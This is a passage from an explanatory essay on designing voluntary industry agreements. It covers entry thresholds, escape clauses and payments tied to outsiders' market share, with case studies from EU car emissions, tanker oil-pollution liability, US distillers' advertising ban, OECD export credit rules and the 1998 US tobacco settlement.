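In February 2007, before either deadline, the Commission concluded that the voluntary agreement had not succeeded and announced legislation. The European Union (2009) adopted it as Regulation 443/2009, which set an average of 130 grams for all new cars registered in the EU. The rule covered 65 percent of the fleet in 2012 and all of it from 2015. Because it applied to every maker, regardless of association, it required no assumption about outsiders.

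Emissions fell fastest after the European Commission announced the law. ACEA's average dropped by 12 grams between 2007 and 2009, more than twice the fall of the previous four years. The voluntary commitment probably deserves little credit for this. The Commission attributed part of the fall to the financial crisis and to government schemes that paid drivers to scrap old cars, and thought that makers might also have been preparing for the law.

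The assumption about outsiders did no visible harm, and it is unclear how much it helped. It gave the Commission a reason to press the Japanese and Koreans, but the EU's strategy already called for agreements with them, so the Commission might have pressed them just as hard without ACEA's clause. Cordes's account suggests that the threat of a law mattered most.

### The tanker owners started with half the fleet

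The tanker owners' agreement of 1969 was to take effect only once enough of the industry had joined. Seven large oil companies, including BP, Esso and Shell, drew up the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Owners that joined promised to clean up oil their ships spilled or to compensate governments that cleaned it up. They insured themselves against these claims, mostly through shipowners' mutual insurance clubs. Claimants did not have to prove that the owner was at fault.

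According to ITOPF, the federation that tanker owners set up alongside the agreement, TOVALOP became fully effective in October 1969, when it covered half of the world's tanker tonnage. Six months later it covered 80 percent. By 1977 it covered 98 percent of the "Free World" fleet, according to a conference paper, *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). That fleet excludes the communist countries, so the 98 percent is not strictly comparable with the 80 percent. Drafters should therefore define the fleet being counted as carefully as they set the percentage required.

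Tonnage was a better measure of participation than the number of owners, which would have given the owner of one coastal tanker the same weight as Shell. A large tanker can spill far more oil than a small one, so tonnage roughly tracked the risk, and owners could hardly dispute the size of their ships.

The growth from 50 to 80 percent conflicts with the ten-firm model, in which membership settles at the threshold because no outsider gains by joining. Tanker owners must have gained something from membership itself. One likely benefit was a better standing with the founders, who were also their customers. An independent owner that hoped to carry oil for BP or Shell had reason to join a scheme that both companies had helped to write. Meeting the duty also cost little in most years, because a member paid an insurance premium and faced a large bill only after a spill.

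A second scheme, CRISTAL, later made the reward for joining TOVALOP explicit. Cargo owners set up this fund to pay compensation beyond what the tanker owner paid. Under CRISTAL's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, any oil company could apply to join, but the fund paid only for spills from tankers enrolled in TOVALOP. A member that hired an unenrolled ship therefore lost the cover its contributions helped finance, which gave it a reason to hire enrolled ships. Owners of unenrolled ships risked losing business without any signatory having to refuse to deal with them.

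This works like the withheld benefit of the battery makers' shared laboratory, except that the tanker owner's customers apply the pressure. It is hard to say how much CRISTAL added. It came after the jump to 80 percent, so it cannot explain that. It may have helped to bring in the rest, but governments were also making liability compulsory. By 1977, 32 countries had ratified an international convention on tanker owners' liability, which displaced TOVALOP in those countries. An owner that expected compulsory liability anyway gave up little by accepting it early.

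Both schemes lasted until February 1997. *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL* (1996), a circular to shipowners from the Norwegian marine insurer Gard, reported that ITOPF's members had voted to end TOVALOP and that the boards had decided not to renew CRISTAL. By then, the schemes had served as the basis for two treaty regimes that did the same job by law.

### When coverage falls after the start

An entry threshold can apply only when the pact takes effect or for as long as the pact lasts. Under its product-design rules, for example, the EU can accept an industry agreement in place of regulation if the signatories cover enough of the market, which the Commission's 2016 guidelines put at 80 percent. If their combined share later falls below that level, the signatories can lose their exemption even if every one of them has kept its promises.

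The signatories' share can fall below 80 percent even if they lose no customers. Suppose the battery industry sells 100,000 units a year, of which the five signatories sell 85,000 and the outsider 15,000. If the signatories' sales stay the same and the outsider's rise to 21,250, the market grows to 106,250 and the signatories' share is exactly 80 percent. If the outsider sells one more battery, their share falls below that level. If testing has also driven some buyers to the outsider, the signatories' compliance has helped end their exemption.

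If coverage drops too far, the exemption ends and the regulator can impose a law on all six firms, so the signatories do not go free as they would under an escape clause. An outsider that would find the law expensive has a reason to join before that happens. An outsider that already meets the likely standard, or could meet it more cheaply than the others, may welcome the end of the exemption.

Coverage also changes for reasons unrelated to competition. In July 1998 Chrysler was an outsider that the Commission had invited to negotiate. By 2000 it had merged with Daimler-Benz, and a Commission report kept by EU Monitor listed DaimlerChrysler as a member of ACEA. Rover had been inside the commitment as part of BMW, but by 2005 it no longer belonged to ACEA, which disclaimed responsibility for its emissions. A pact should state whether a factory remains bound after its owner sells it.

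The source of the data can change the result. The carmakers' monitors used the associations' own emissions figures until 2002 and then switched to official ones. The two differed by only about 1 percent, but comparing ACEA's own figure for 2002 with the official one for 2003 would have shown no progress, while a consistent series showed a fall of 1.2 percent. An error of that size could end a pact that lapses when coverage drops below 80 percent.

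For these reasons, the market share required to keep a pact in force should be lower than the share required to start it. The battery makers might require 80 percent of sales at the outset and 70 percent afterwards, averaged over two years and taken from official records, with a year to recruit new members if they fall short. The outsider could then double its share to 30 percent without putting the pact at risk. Where a regulator sets the threshold, signatories cannot relax it this way, and their only protection is to recruit well beyond the minimum while outsiders are still small.

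### Between a veto and a free ride

A firm can block the pact by staying out if the threshold is higher than the combined market share of all the other firms. For example, a firm with 12 percent of the market can block a pact with a threshold of 90 percent, but not one with a threshold of 85 percent. The drafter can use this rule to quickly see which firms could block the pact at each threshold.

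If each carmakers' association is treated as a single party with its 1998 market share, ACEA could have met an 80 percent threshold alone, and the pact would have taken effect even if the Japanese and Korean makers had stayed out. A 90 percent threshold would have given JAMA a veto, because ACEA and KAMA together had only 88 percent. A 98 percent threshold would also have given KAMA a veto, even though it had less than 3 percent of the market. The Korean makers resisted longest, so under that threshold the smallest party could have delayed everyone else's cuts.

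KAMA gained a little of this power anyway. In October 1999 EU governments asked the Commission to propose measures, including laws, if "one or more" of the associations would not honour its commitment. When KAMA fell behind a few years later, the Commission warned that its failure could affect the whole approach. In 2003 Korean cars emitted 16 grams more than ACEA's but made up 3 percent of sales, so the gap raised the market average by only half a gram. A breach that small is a poor reason to end a pact, and drafters can avoid this by weighting each party's failure by its market share.

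Low thresholds worked fairly well in both cases, but each pact had another way to bring in outsiders. The tanker owners could start at half the fleet because membership brought commercial advantages. ACEA could start with no threshold because the Commission could threaten the Japanese and Korean carmakers with a law. Without that threat, JAMA's members, with 12 percent of the market, might have stayed outside for the whole ten years, and ACEA's only remedy would have been to ask for a review.

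A pact with no regulator behind it and no benefit to withhold has to rely more on its threshold. The drafter can identify the firms whose absence would ruin the pact and set a threshold that can't be met without them but can be met without the others. For the carmakers, a threshold between about 89 and 97 percent would have required the Japanese firms to join but let the pact begin without the Korean ones. When shares are uncertain, the lower end of such a range is safer, just as a lower threshold is safer when costs are uncertain.

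## Writing the clause that releases signatories when a rival breaks ranks

An entry threshold protects signatories only until the pact begins. If a rival undercuts them after that, an escape clause determines how they may respond. A loose clause can let a rumour of a breach end the pact, while one that is too strict doesn't help a firm that is losing customers.

### Eight questions for the drafter

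To illustrate the choices, suppose the battery makers' pact has a full fire test and a shorter, cheaper one. A signatory could invoke any of the weak wordings below whenever testing became inconvenient. The numbers in the strong wordings are only examples.

| Question | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | Any competitor | An outsider with at least 5 percent of home-battery sales |
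| Which act is the trigger? | Failing to take fire safety seriously | Delivering more than 500 batteries of a high-capacity model that has not passed the full test |
| What evidence does it take? | A signatory's reasonable belief | Delivery records, and the outsider's failure to produce a test certificate within 14 days of a request |
| Who decides? | Each signatory for itself | Three engineers with no ties to any battery maker, within 30 days |
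| How much does the duty relax? | Signatories may suspend the agreement | Signatories may use the short test for models that compete with the untested one |
| What floor remains? | Signatories will go on acting responsibly | Every battery has an automatic cut-off switch, whatever other firms do |
| Who must hear of it? | Other signatories, where appropriate | Other signatories, the regulator and the public, within 7 days, with the panel's reasons |
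| How does the duty return? | When conditions allow | After 12 months, or 60 days after the outsider's model passes the full test, if that is sooner |

"Any competitor" is too broad because it includes firms too small to win customers from anyone, as well as fellow signatories. A signatory that skips the test has broken a promise, so the other signatories can fine or expel it under the pact. Outsiders need a separate clause because they have made no such promise.

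The trigger should be something a rival has done, such as delivering batteries, because announcing a product takes very little effort. If an announcement were enough, signatories might relax their testing over a model that never went on sale. The request for a certificate lets the outsider easily correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.

A panel takes time to decide, and a signatory that is losing orders may not be able to wait long for relief. Firms that judge their rivals for themselves, as AI developers do under their own escape clauses, avoid the delay but lose the independent check. A short deadline for the panel is a reasonable compromise, provided the text states that signatories remain bound until the panel decides.

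Drafters can easily overlook how the release ends. Once all five signatories have switched to the short test, the first to go back to the full one has higher costs than the other four, so each may wait for the others and the temporary relief may become permanent. A fixed end date avoids this because all five return to the full test on the same day.

### How quickly false alarms end a pact

Suppose a clause covers four rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of triggering it, through either a real breach or a false alarm. If the four act independently, the chance that none of them triggers it in a given year is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66 percent. Over three years, it is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28 percent. If the first trigger ends the pact, the pact will probably end within two years.

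The drafter can improve these odds in several ways.

| Version of the clause | Pact lasts one year | Pact lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals count, 10 percent chance each | 66% | 28% |
| Only the two largest rivals count | 81% | 53% |
| Four rivals count, but a panel throws out false alarms, which are half of the total | 81% | 54% |
| Two rivals count, and the panel throws out false alarms | 90% | 74% |
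| Two of the four rivals must set it off in the same year | 95% | 85% |

The last version looks best, but it gives signatories no relief if one large rival takes a third of the market with untested batteries while the other three behave well. A drafter could instead require that the rivals in breach together hold a minimum share of sales.

Independence is a strong assumption. Rivals watch one another, and a cheap new battery cell might tempt all four to skip the test in the same year. If they always made the same choice, the pact would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year and a 73 percent chance of lasting three. Real industries probably fall between these figures and the ones in the first row.

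The amount of relief matters as much as the odds of a trigger. If a trigger releases signatories fully and permanently, the duty has only a 28 percent chance of surviving into its fourth year. If each trigger instead suspends the whole duty for the following year, the duty is in force about 66 percent of the time, for as long as the pact lasts. Graded relief might reduce the duty by a quarter for the following year for each rival that sets off the clause, in which case the duty averages 90 percent of its full level. That average is the same whether the rivals act independently or together, so a drafter who cannot estimate how far they copy one another has a further reason to prefer graded relief.

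### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

American distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936 and television advertising in 1948, though federal law required neither, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* describes the radio ban as a concession to people angered by the end of Prohibition. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and made no such promise.

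In March 1996 Seagram, a member of the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, showed a 30-second spot for Crown Royal whisky during an equestrian event on cable television. The industry's code barred commercials but permitted sponsorship, and Seagram called the spot a sponsor's "message" rather than a commercial. A director of the council told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that she could not comment on whether the spot broke the code, and that nobody had contacted the review committee about it.

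In June Seagram ran the same spot on a television station in Texas. The company complained that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. It then bought time on a station in the Boston area, and in October it began advertising gin on the radio. On 7 November the council voted to drop the ban. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*, the council wanted distillers to be as free to use radio and television as brewers and winemakers were.

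The ban had no written escape clause. Seagram was a signatory, and its defection took about eight months to release the rest. The brewers and winemakers were outsiders and were not breaking ranks, since they had never given up broadcast advertising. A clause triggered by advertising from "any competitor" would therefore have released the distillers on the first day.

Seagram's defection may have affected when the ban was repealed more than whether it was repealed. Spirits sales had been falling for decades, and in 1995 brewers spent $626 million on television advertising alone, nearly three times what distillers spent on all advertising. The Supreme Court's 1996 ruling in *44 Liquormart* had also strengthened the legal protection of liquor advertising, which made a government ban less likely if the voluntary one ended. The voluntary ban had stayed in place even though another distiller, Allied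 Domecq, had been running broadcast advertisements for its Presidente brandy for five years.

Clearer terms might have slowed the collapse. The code was unclear about whether a sponsor's message was a commercial, and the review committee had received no complaint that would have forced it to decide. The members could also have tried partial relief, such as a rule allowing only late-evening advertisements, which would have kept some of the restraint. Seagram was already showing its spots after 9 p.m. on the station near Boston, but it wanted the same access as beer and wine, so it might have rejected a compromise.

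After the repeal, part of the restraint survived because the four main television networks refused to carry spirits advertisements. President Clinton praised them for it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Urges TV, Radio to Reject Liquor Ads* (1996) reported. Distillers turned to radio and cable instead, running thousands of advertisements on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes over about four years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists' legal rights. Two members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, tried to open an inquiry in July 1997, but the commission split 2–2.

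The Distilled Spirits Council kept a code on the content and placement of advertisements, and later published how it handled complaints. Its *Semi-Annual Code Report* for 2004 describes an industry member's objection to the placement of a Hennessy cognac advertisement in *Vibe* magazine. A firm could therefore ask for a ruling on a rival's conduct instead of copying it. The council's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* now also covers spirits brands whose owners are not members.

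### Matching a rival's terms in export credit

Governments help their exporters by lending to foreign buyers or guaranteeing bank loans to them. If each government offers softer terms than the last, they end up competing on subsidies. The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) limits this competition. It has been in effect since April 1978 and now has eleven participants, including the European Union, the United States, Japan and Korea, but not China.

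The Arrangement is a self-described gentlemen's agreement between governments rather than firms. It caps government support at 85 percent of the export contract in most cases and limits repayment to 15 years for most projects. It also sets minimum interest rates and minimum charges for the risk that the buyer will not pay.

The escape clause is a right to match. Suppose a government outside the pact offers a 20-year loan for a new hospital. A participant may then offer 20 years as well, and the offer counts as complying with the rules. First it has to follow a set procedure:

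1. It makes every reasonable effort to verify that a government is really backing the rival terms. It can ask another participant for a face-to-face meeting, and that participant must agree to the request within ten working days.
2. It notifies all the other participants of the terms it intends to support. The notice rules are the same as if a participant had made the rival offer. A loan for longer than ten years and above a set value, 10 million units of the International Monetary Fund's accounting currency, requires at least ten calendar days' notice.
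3. If the waiting period would run past the deadline for bids, it gives notice of its intention as early as possible and need not hold back its commitment.

This relief is graded, since the participant may go only as far as the rival's terms, and its next loan falls under the normal rules again unless it has another offer to match. Telling every participant also makes it harder to invent a rival offer. The weak point is that the government that wants to match also judges whether it has verified the offer enough.

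The limits on matching could also be clearer. Since November 2021 participants have banned support for new coal-fired power plants without carbon capture. The right to match covers "financial terms and conditions", which suggests that a participant cannot use it to finance such a plant just because an outsider has done so. But the same article treats matched terms as complying with the chapter that contains the ban, so a government could argue that it can. A sentence excluding prohibited projects from matching would settle this.

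The Arrangement handles a participant's breach differently. If one participant suspects another of offering terms that are too generous, it tells the secretariat, which informs the rest. The accused government has two working days to explain its offer. Any participant can then ask for a meeting within five working days, and the disputed terms may not take effect until the meeting reaches an outcome. This procedure stops an offer that breaks the rules before anyone has to match it, but it cannot work against an outsider, which has not agreed to wait.

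### How Chinese lending has tested the matching rule

China was the world's largest provider of medium- and long-term export credit in 2024, with $23.5 billion of a global total of $115.4 billion, according to Global Trade Review's *US Exim urged to tackle content rules and staffing issues*. A fifth of the market is a large share for a non-signatory, but the amount of lending does not show how soft the terms were. The American export credit agency, EXIM, still follows the OECD rules, although it has a programme that provides finance specifically to counter Chinese export subsidies, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Export-Import Bank of the United States*.

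Matching has helped exporters less than the written rules imply. Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026), a paper from the employers' federations that advise the OECD, describes the procedures as "often ineffective in practice", especially against non-participants. A competing offer can arrive with little notice, and an exporter may lose the contract while its government carries out checks. The terms may be confidential, so nobody can verify them. The rival may also combine the loan with aid or state investment that matching does not cover. The paper adds that governments seem to apply the rule unevenly.

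Business at OECD represents exporters who would gain from softer loans, and in its paper it asks for government support of up to 95 percent of the exported value. It therefore has an interest in describing the current rules as unworkable. Its complaint about secrecy is still plausible, because the rules give participants the right to question each other but not outsiders. The OECD's totals also leave out credit from non-participants.

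The participants also changed the general rules in July 2023. They extended the standard repayment limit to 15 years, from 8.5 years for rich OECD countries and 10 years for others. For nuclear projects and many climate projects, they raised it from 18 years to 22. They also allowed a discount of up to 15 percent on the minimum risk charge for some long loans to weaker borrowers. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) attributes the reform partly to an "increasingly competitive landscape", as well as to the needs of projects and a wish to support green investment.

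Matching an outsider's terms on one loan leaves the rule in place for the next, but a longer repayment limit applies to every loan, whether or not an outsider is bidding. The longer limit may be sensible for a wind farm that takes 20 years to pay for itself. But if outsiders respond by offering still longer terms, the participants will face the same pressure again, with a looser limit already in place. It is too early to tell whether that is happening.

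The January 2026 version of the Arrangement left the matching rule unchanged. In June 2026, Business at OECD and the European Banking Federation warned in their *Statement on the Future of the OECD Arrangement* that the Arrangement could lose relevance without further reform, and called for updated rules, wider membership or both. EXIM says the G7 export credit agencies have agreed to work together on a second round of modernisation.

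Business at OECD argues that a quick and reliable matching process would give outsiders a reason to join, presumably because softer terms would no longer win them contracts. One outsider, Brazil, joined part of the system in 2007 by entering a new agreement on aircraft credit, but litigation and a renegotiated text probably did more to bring that about than the right to match. Brazil and Canada had fought over aircraft subsidies at the World Trade Organization, and in 2003 the participants rewrote the Arrangement as a result, partly to make it easier for non-participants to apply.

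### Deterring a breach without spreading it

An escape clause can persuade a cautious firm to sign. Suppose the pact earns each battery maker 10 million euros a year, but one of them sees a one-in-three chance each year that a rival will break ranks and cost it 36 million in profit. Its expected loss is 12 million, so it refuses to sign. If the clause would let it recover half of what it lost, the expected loss falls to 6 million and signing is worthwhile. Governments may have reasoned this way about export credit, but there is no way to test whether they would have joined the Arrangement without matching.

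The clause can also deter breaches. A signatory that stops testing gets its 32 million only while the other four keep testing. If its breach releases them and they stop too, it gets nothing. The outsider would lose the 40 million it gains from the signatories' testing.

However, under the same figures, a signatory benefits from being the first to claim a breach. If each firm judges for itself, the first to stop testing gains an extra 22 million for as long as the other four wait for better evidence. Those four are left with 2 million each. Once a second firm stops, the remaining three lose 6 million each and have a strong reason to stop too. A false alarm can therefore end all the testing, just as a real breach can.

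A panel that releases all five signatories at once removes the advantage of going first. Each signatory would then give up the 10 million it gains from the pact, so it would want the release only if it expected to win back lost business worth more than that.

Graded relief limits the damage but also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the short test costs half as much as the full one and does half as much good. A signatory that abandons testing while the other four switch to the short test gains 16 million, which is more than the 10 million it gets by complying. The pact can remove this incentive by requiring each signatory to pay a deposit, which it forfeits if it cheats. A deposit of just over 6 million would be enough, compared with just over 22 million if the others had to continue with the full test.

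An outsider will not pay a deposit, so the drafter has to rely on relief to deter it. If the signatories switch to the short test, the outsider's benefit from their testing falls from 40 million to 20 million. That 20 million loss will deter it from launching an untested model that would earn it 15 million, but not one that would earn it 50 million.

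## Tying payments to outsiders' market share: the US tobacco settlement

The US tobacco settlement of 1998 gave state governments a financial reason to require deposits from cigarette makers that did not join it. When those companies gain market share, the companies that joined may pay the states less. A state can protect its income by passing a law that makes outsiders set money aside for every cigarette they sell, which they would not do voluntarily.

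### Who pays, and why outsiders could undercut

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The governments gave up their existing and similar future claims for the cost of treating smoking-related illness. In return, the companies accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to make yearly payments with no end date. More than 45 companies eventually joined, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General.

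The text of the agreement, published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), sets base payments for the original four companies of $4.5 billion in 2000, rising to $9 billion a year from 2018. An independent auditor raises these sums for inflation, by at least 3 percent a year, and lowers them as the companies' sales fall. Each state receives a fixed share of the total, which for Missouri is about 2.27 percent, according to a Missouri Courts opinion.

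A company that sells more cigarettes pays more, so the payment works much like a charge on each pack. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, estimated that this raised prices by about 35 cents a pack. Outsiders owed nothing, so they could undercut the signatories by up to that amount, and they were also free of the marketing limits. Figures from NAAG (2023) imply that the firms still outside the settlement in 2003 had sold only about 0.4 percent of the country's cigarettes in 1997, before the settlement.

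### What later joiners were offered

Smaller cigarette makers that joined within 60 days would pay only on the part of their market share above their 1998 level or 125 percent of their 1997 level, whichever was higher. For example, a firm with 1 percent of the market in 1997 and 1.1 percent in 1998 would owe nothing until its share passed 1.25 percent.

A firm that signed after the 60 days had to pay on everything it sold, and it owed back payments as if it had been a signatory since 1998. The early offer gave firms a strong reason to join quickly, but the back payments made joining more expensive each year an outsider waited. An outsider that had grown fast on low prices therefore had the most to pay, although it was the kind of firm the signatories most needed to bring in.

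A firm that joins the settlement and does not pay harms the other signatories as much as an outsider that makes no deposits, as arbitrators pointed out in a November 2023 award, the Maryland Attorney General's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023). According to the award, General Tobacco was the largest outsider when it joined in July 2004, and it got twelve years to make its back payments. It made the 2005 payment but fell short in 2006, and 42 states agreed to let it go on selling cigarettes anyway. It kept missing payments until the states took action against it.

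### The adjustment formula

The agreement calls its payment adjustment the non-participating manufacturer adjustment. The auditor works it out in four steps:

1. Add up the 1997 market shares of all the current signatories and subtract 2 percentage points. The result is the base share.
2. Add up the same firms' market shares in the latest sales year.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the result is above zero, it is the market share loss.
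4. Multiply the loss by three to get the percentage by which that year's payments may fall.

Suppose the signatories had 99.6 percent of the market in 1997 and have 92 percent now. The base share is 97.6 percent, so the loss is 5.6 points and the possible cut is 16.8 percent.

The multiplier of three applies only up to a loss of 16⅔ points, at which the cut reaches 50 percent. With a base share of 97.6 percent, each further point lost adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the cut, so a loss of 30 points would reduce payments to the states by about 58 percent. The cut reaches 100 percent only if the signatories lose the whole market.

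Two further conditions apply. First, the firms that signed in the first two weeks must be shipping no more cigarettes than in 1997, a condition that is easy to meet while smoking is in decline. Second, a firm of economic consultants, hired jointly by the original signatories and the states, must find that the settlement's disadvantages were "a significant factor" in the loss. No party can appeal the consultants' finding.

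The significant-factor test requires only that the settlement contributed substantially to the loss. If half of the 5.6 points came from the settlement and half from an outsider's better product, the consultants could still find the settlement a significant factor, and the cut would be the full 16.8 percent. A clause meant purely as compensation would count only the half that the settlement caused.

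The signatories already pay less when they sell fewer cigarettes. The adjustment cuts their payments further, and the multiplier makes that cut larger. A presentation on the Kentucky Legislature's site calls the tripling "punitive". That is fair if the purpose is to compensate the companies, but the tripling makes more sense as a way to get states to act against outsiders.

The base share changes as firms join, but a firm that sold nothing in 1997 adds nothing to it. If such a firm now has 2 percent of the market and signs, the signatories' current share rises by 2 points, which reduces their loss by 2 points and the cut in their payments by 6 percentage points. The states therefore have a reason to recruit outsiders as well as to charge them.

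The formula for dividing the relief among the original four gives the first claim to companies whose share of the four's combined sales has fallen since 1997, even if they lost customers to another signatory rather than to an outsider. The initial rate is $20 for every thousand cigarettes of lost share. If the four ship 400 billion cigarettes and one company's share of them has dropped from 25 to 22 percent, it can claim up to $240 million before the others get anything.

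Another clause works in the opposite direction. If the signatories' combined market share reaches 99.05 percent, the original companies owe a further base sum of $300 million a year for public education about smoking. According to NAAG's figures, outsiders had more than 5 percent of the market in every year from 2003 to 2022, so the clause did not apply in those years.

### How the cut falls on the states

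A state avoids the cut entirely if it had a suitable law on outsiders in force for the whole year and "diligently enforced" it. Its part of the cut is then divided among the states that cannot show this, in proportion to their normal payment shares. No state can lose more than its whole payment for the year.

Suppose ten equal states are each due $100 million and the possible cut is 16.8 percent, or $168 million in total.

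| States that did not enforce | Each of them loses | Signatories save |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing |
| One | $100 million | $100 million |
| Two | $84 million | $168 million |
| Five | $33.6 million | $168 million |
| All ten | $16.8 million | $168 million |

If only one state fails to enforce, the cap limits the cut to $100 million. The signatories still have to pay the remaining $68 million, because the other nine states are exempt from the cut. If all ten states enforce, the signatories get no relief, however much business they have lost. The clause therefore insures them against lax enforcement by the states, and only indirectly against losing business to outsiders.

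A lower cap applies if a state passes the agreement's model law and defends it in court, but a judge strikes it down. The state can then lose at most 65 percent of its payment. If it were one of the two laggards in the table, it would lose $65 million instead of $84 million, and the remaining $19 million would be added to the other laggard's cut. That would bring the other laggard's cut to $103 million, which the general cap would reduce to $100 million, and the signatories would give up the last $3 million.

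Without this reallocation, states could free ride on one another. Cigarette makers' market share is measured nationally, so a state that receives a tenth of the payments would bear only a tenth of the reduction caused by its own lax enforcement. With the reallocation, a state that is lax while the others enforce can lose its entire payment.

The penalty is weakest when few states enforce the law. Suppose enforcement costs each state $20 million a year. If the other nine enforce, the tenth will too, because doing so saves it $100 million. If none of the others does, enforcing would save it only $16.8 million, so it won't. It is then an equilibrium for every state to enforce and also for none to, just as "everyone signs" and "nobody signs" can both be equilibria under an entry threshold. If enforcement costs less than $16.8 million, a state gains by enforcing regardless of what the others do.

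The actual cost of enforcement was probably fairly low. Maryland, for instance, relied mostly on existing staff in two agencies, adding an outside accounting firm and a few legal staff between 2005 and 2007. States that lost money under the clause may have misjudged what counted as diligence rather than deliberately limited their spending on enforcement.

### Escrow laws and the refund loophole

The law a state had to pass and enforce is known as an escrow law. Under the model version, a cigarette maker must either join the settlement or deposit money for each cigarette it sells in the state. The deposit stays in a bank for 25 years and earns interest. The state can draw on the money if it wins or settles a health claim against the firm; otherwise the firm gets the deposit back. The agreement requires the law to remove the signatories' cost disadvantage in that state, although a refundable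 deposit is only roughly as burdensome as a permanent payment.

All the settling states passed the model law, but the 2023 award describes several flaws that soon became apparent. An outsider could sell cigarettes for as long as 15 months before a deposit was due, then take its profit and move on to another state. A court could ban an outsider's sales only after the company had knowingly broken the law twice. Many of these companies were abroad, in countries where an American state could hardly serve a lawsuit, let alone collect a judgment.

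The worst flaw affected outsiders that did pay. Under a clause known as the allocable share release, an outsider could reclaim its deposit in a state except for the fraction that matched the state's share of the national settlement. This had little effect for a firm that sold evenly across the country. But a firm that sold only in Missouri and deposited $10 million there had to leave behind only about 2.27 percent, or $227,000. By concentrating its sales, a firm could obey the law and still keep most of its cost advantage.

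By 2005 most states had repealed this refund and passed further laws setting up a public directory of approved cigarette brands. If an outsider had not made its deposits, a state could remove it from the directory and then act against any wholesaler or shop that sold its products. This let the state stop sales at the local warehouse instead of pursuing a factory overseas.

The states drafted these changes in consultation with the signatories. Before adopting them, the states obtained written promises that repealing the refund would not disqualify their existing laws. They needed these promises because the agreement guaranteed approval only for the model law as written, including its flaws. A drafter who attaches a model law to an agreement should also include a way to correct the law without risking anyone's exemption.

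### Outsiders' market share since 1999

| Sales year | Outsiders' share | Market share loss (points) | Possible cut in payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.8% | 0.7 | 2.3% | $81 million |
| 2003 | 8.4% | 5.9 | 17.8% | $1,148 million |
| 2005 | 6.1% | 3.8 | 11.5% | $753 million |
| 2007 | 5.7% | 3.3 | 9.9% | $749 million |
| 2013 | 6.4% | 4.0 | 12.1% | $824 million |
| 2018 | 7.2% | 4.8 | 14.3% | $972 million |
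| 2021 | 10.2% | 7.8 | 23.4% | $1,721 million |
| 2022 | 9.8% | 7.4 | 22.1% | $1,549 million |

*Selected years from NAAG. The amounts are the most that the signatories could claim, before any state proves diligence.*

Outsiders' share dropped from 8.3 percent in 2004 to 6.1 percent in 2005, when most states had just closed the refund loophole and set up directories. The new laws may not explain the whole drop, because much of it depends on how the auditor counts loose tobacco for hand-rolled cigarettes. These figures count every 0.0325 ounces as one cigarette. At 0.09 ounces per cigarette, which NAAG also reports, outsiders' share fell only from 6.2 to 5.8 percent. General Tobacco's decision to join will also have lowered outsiders' share by reclassifying some sales, without reducing the number of cigarettes sold.

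A lot of money depended on the choice of conversion rate. Outsiders' share for 2003 was 8.4 percent under one rate and 5.9 percent under the other. If the base share were the same under both, the 2.5-point difference, once tripled, would come to about 7.5 percent of that year's payments.

The laws may still have held outsiders back. Outsiders' share stayed between about 5.7 and 6.9 percent from 2005 to 2017, even though the settlement kept raising the signatories' costs. It then climbed to a peak of 10.2 percent in 2021. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas might serve as a comparison, because they had settled with the companies separately and the agreement gave them no reason to pass escrow laws. However, NAAG's figures are national and do not show whether outsiders did better in those states. The system did not eliminate the loss in any year in NAAG's table, so the signatories could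 claim an adjustment for every year.

Outsiders' market share rose even though their sales appear to have fallen. According to NAAG (2026), the whole market shrank from 442 billion cigarettes in 1999 to 160 billion in 2025. Applying outsiders' shares to each year's total suggests they sold roughly 34 billion cigarettes in 2003 and 19 billion in 2022. The formula depends only on share, so it can cut the states' income even while outsiders' sales are falling.

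The possible adjustments for 2003 to 2024 total about $23 billion, including $1.69 billion for 2024, based on the figures in NAAG's *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments IX (c)(1) and IX (c)(2)* (2025). How much of that the signatories could keep depended on the meaning of "diligently enforced", which the agreement did not define.

### Ten years to settle one year's payments

The companies and states settled their disputes about the years 1999 to 2002. For 2003, the auditor declined to apply the adjustment. That decision cost the original signatories more than $1 billion and those that joined later about $80 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Arbitration to begin in tobacco agreement dispute*.

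The parties first had to establish who would hear the case. Under the agreement, three former federal judges arbitrate disputes over the auditor's decisions. Indiana argued that its own enforcement was not subject to arbitration and that, even if it were, a single national panel should not decide it. The Indiana Lawyer's *State must arbitrate with tobacco companies* reported that the state lost. The arbitration began in 2010, with 17 companies seeking credits from 52 states and territories.

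While it was under way, 22 of these governments settled. The first deal, with 19 of them, released about $4 billion to the states and gave the companies credits against future payments, as CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes* reported. Philip Morris expected a credit of about $450 million. The deal also revised the adjustment for later years.

Fifteen states held out for a ruling, which came on 11 September 2013, nearly ten years after the sales year in question ended. According to Tobacco Law Blog (2013), nine were found to have been diligent: New York, Iowa, Ohio, Washington, Colorado, Illinois, Oregon, North Dakota and Maine. Indiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Kentucky and New Mexico were found not to have been.

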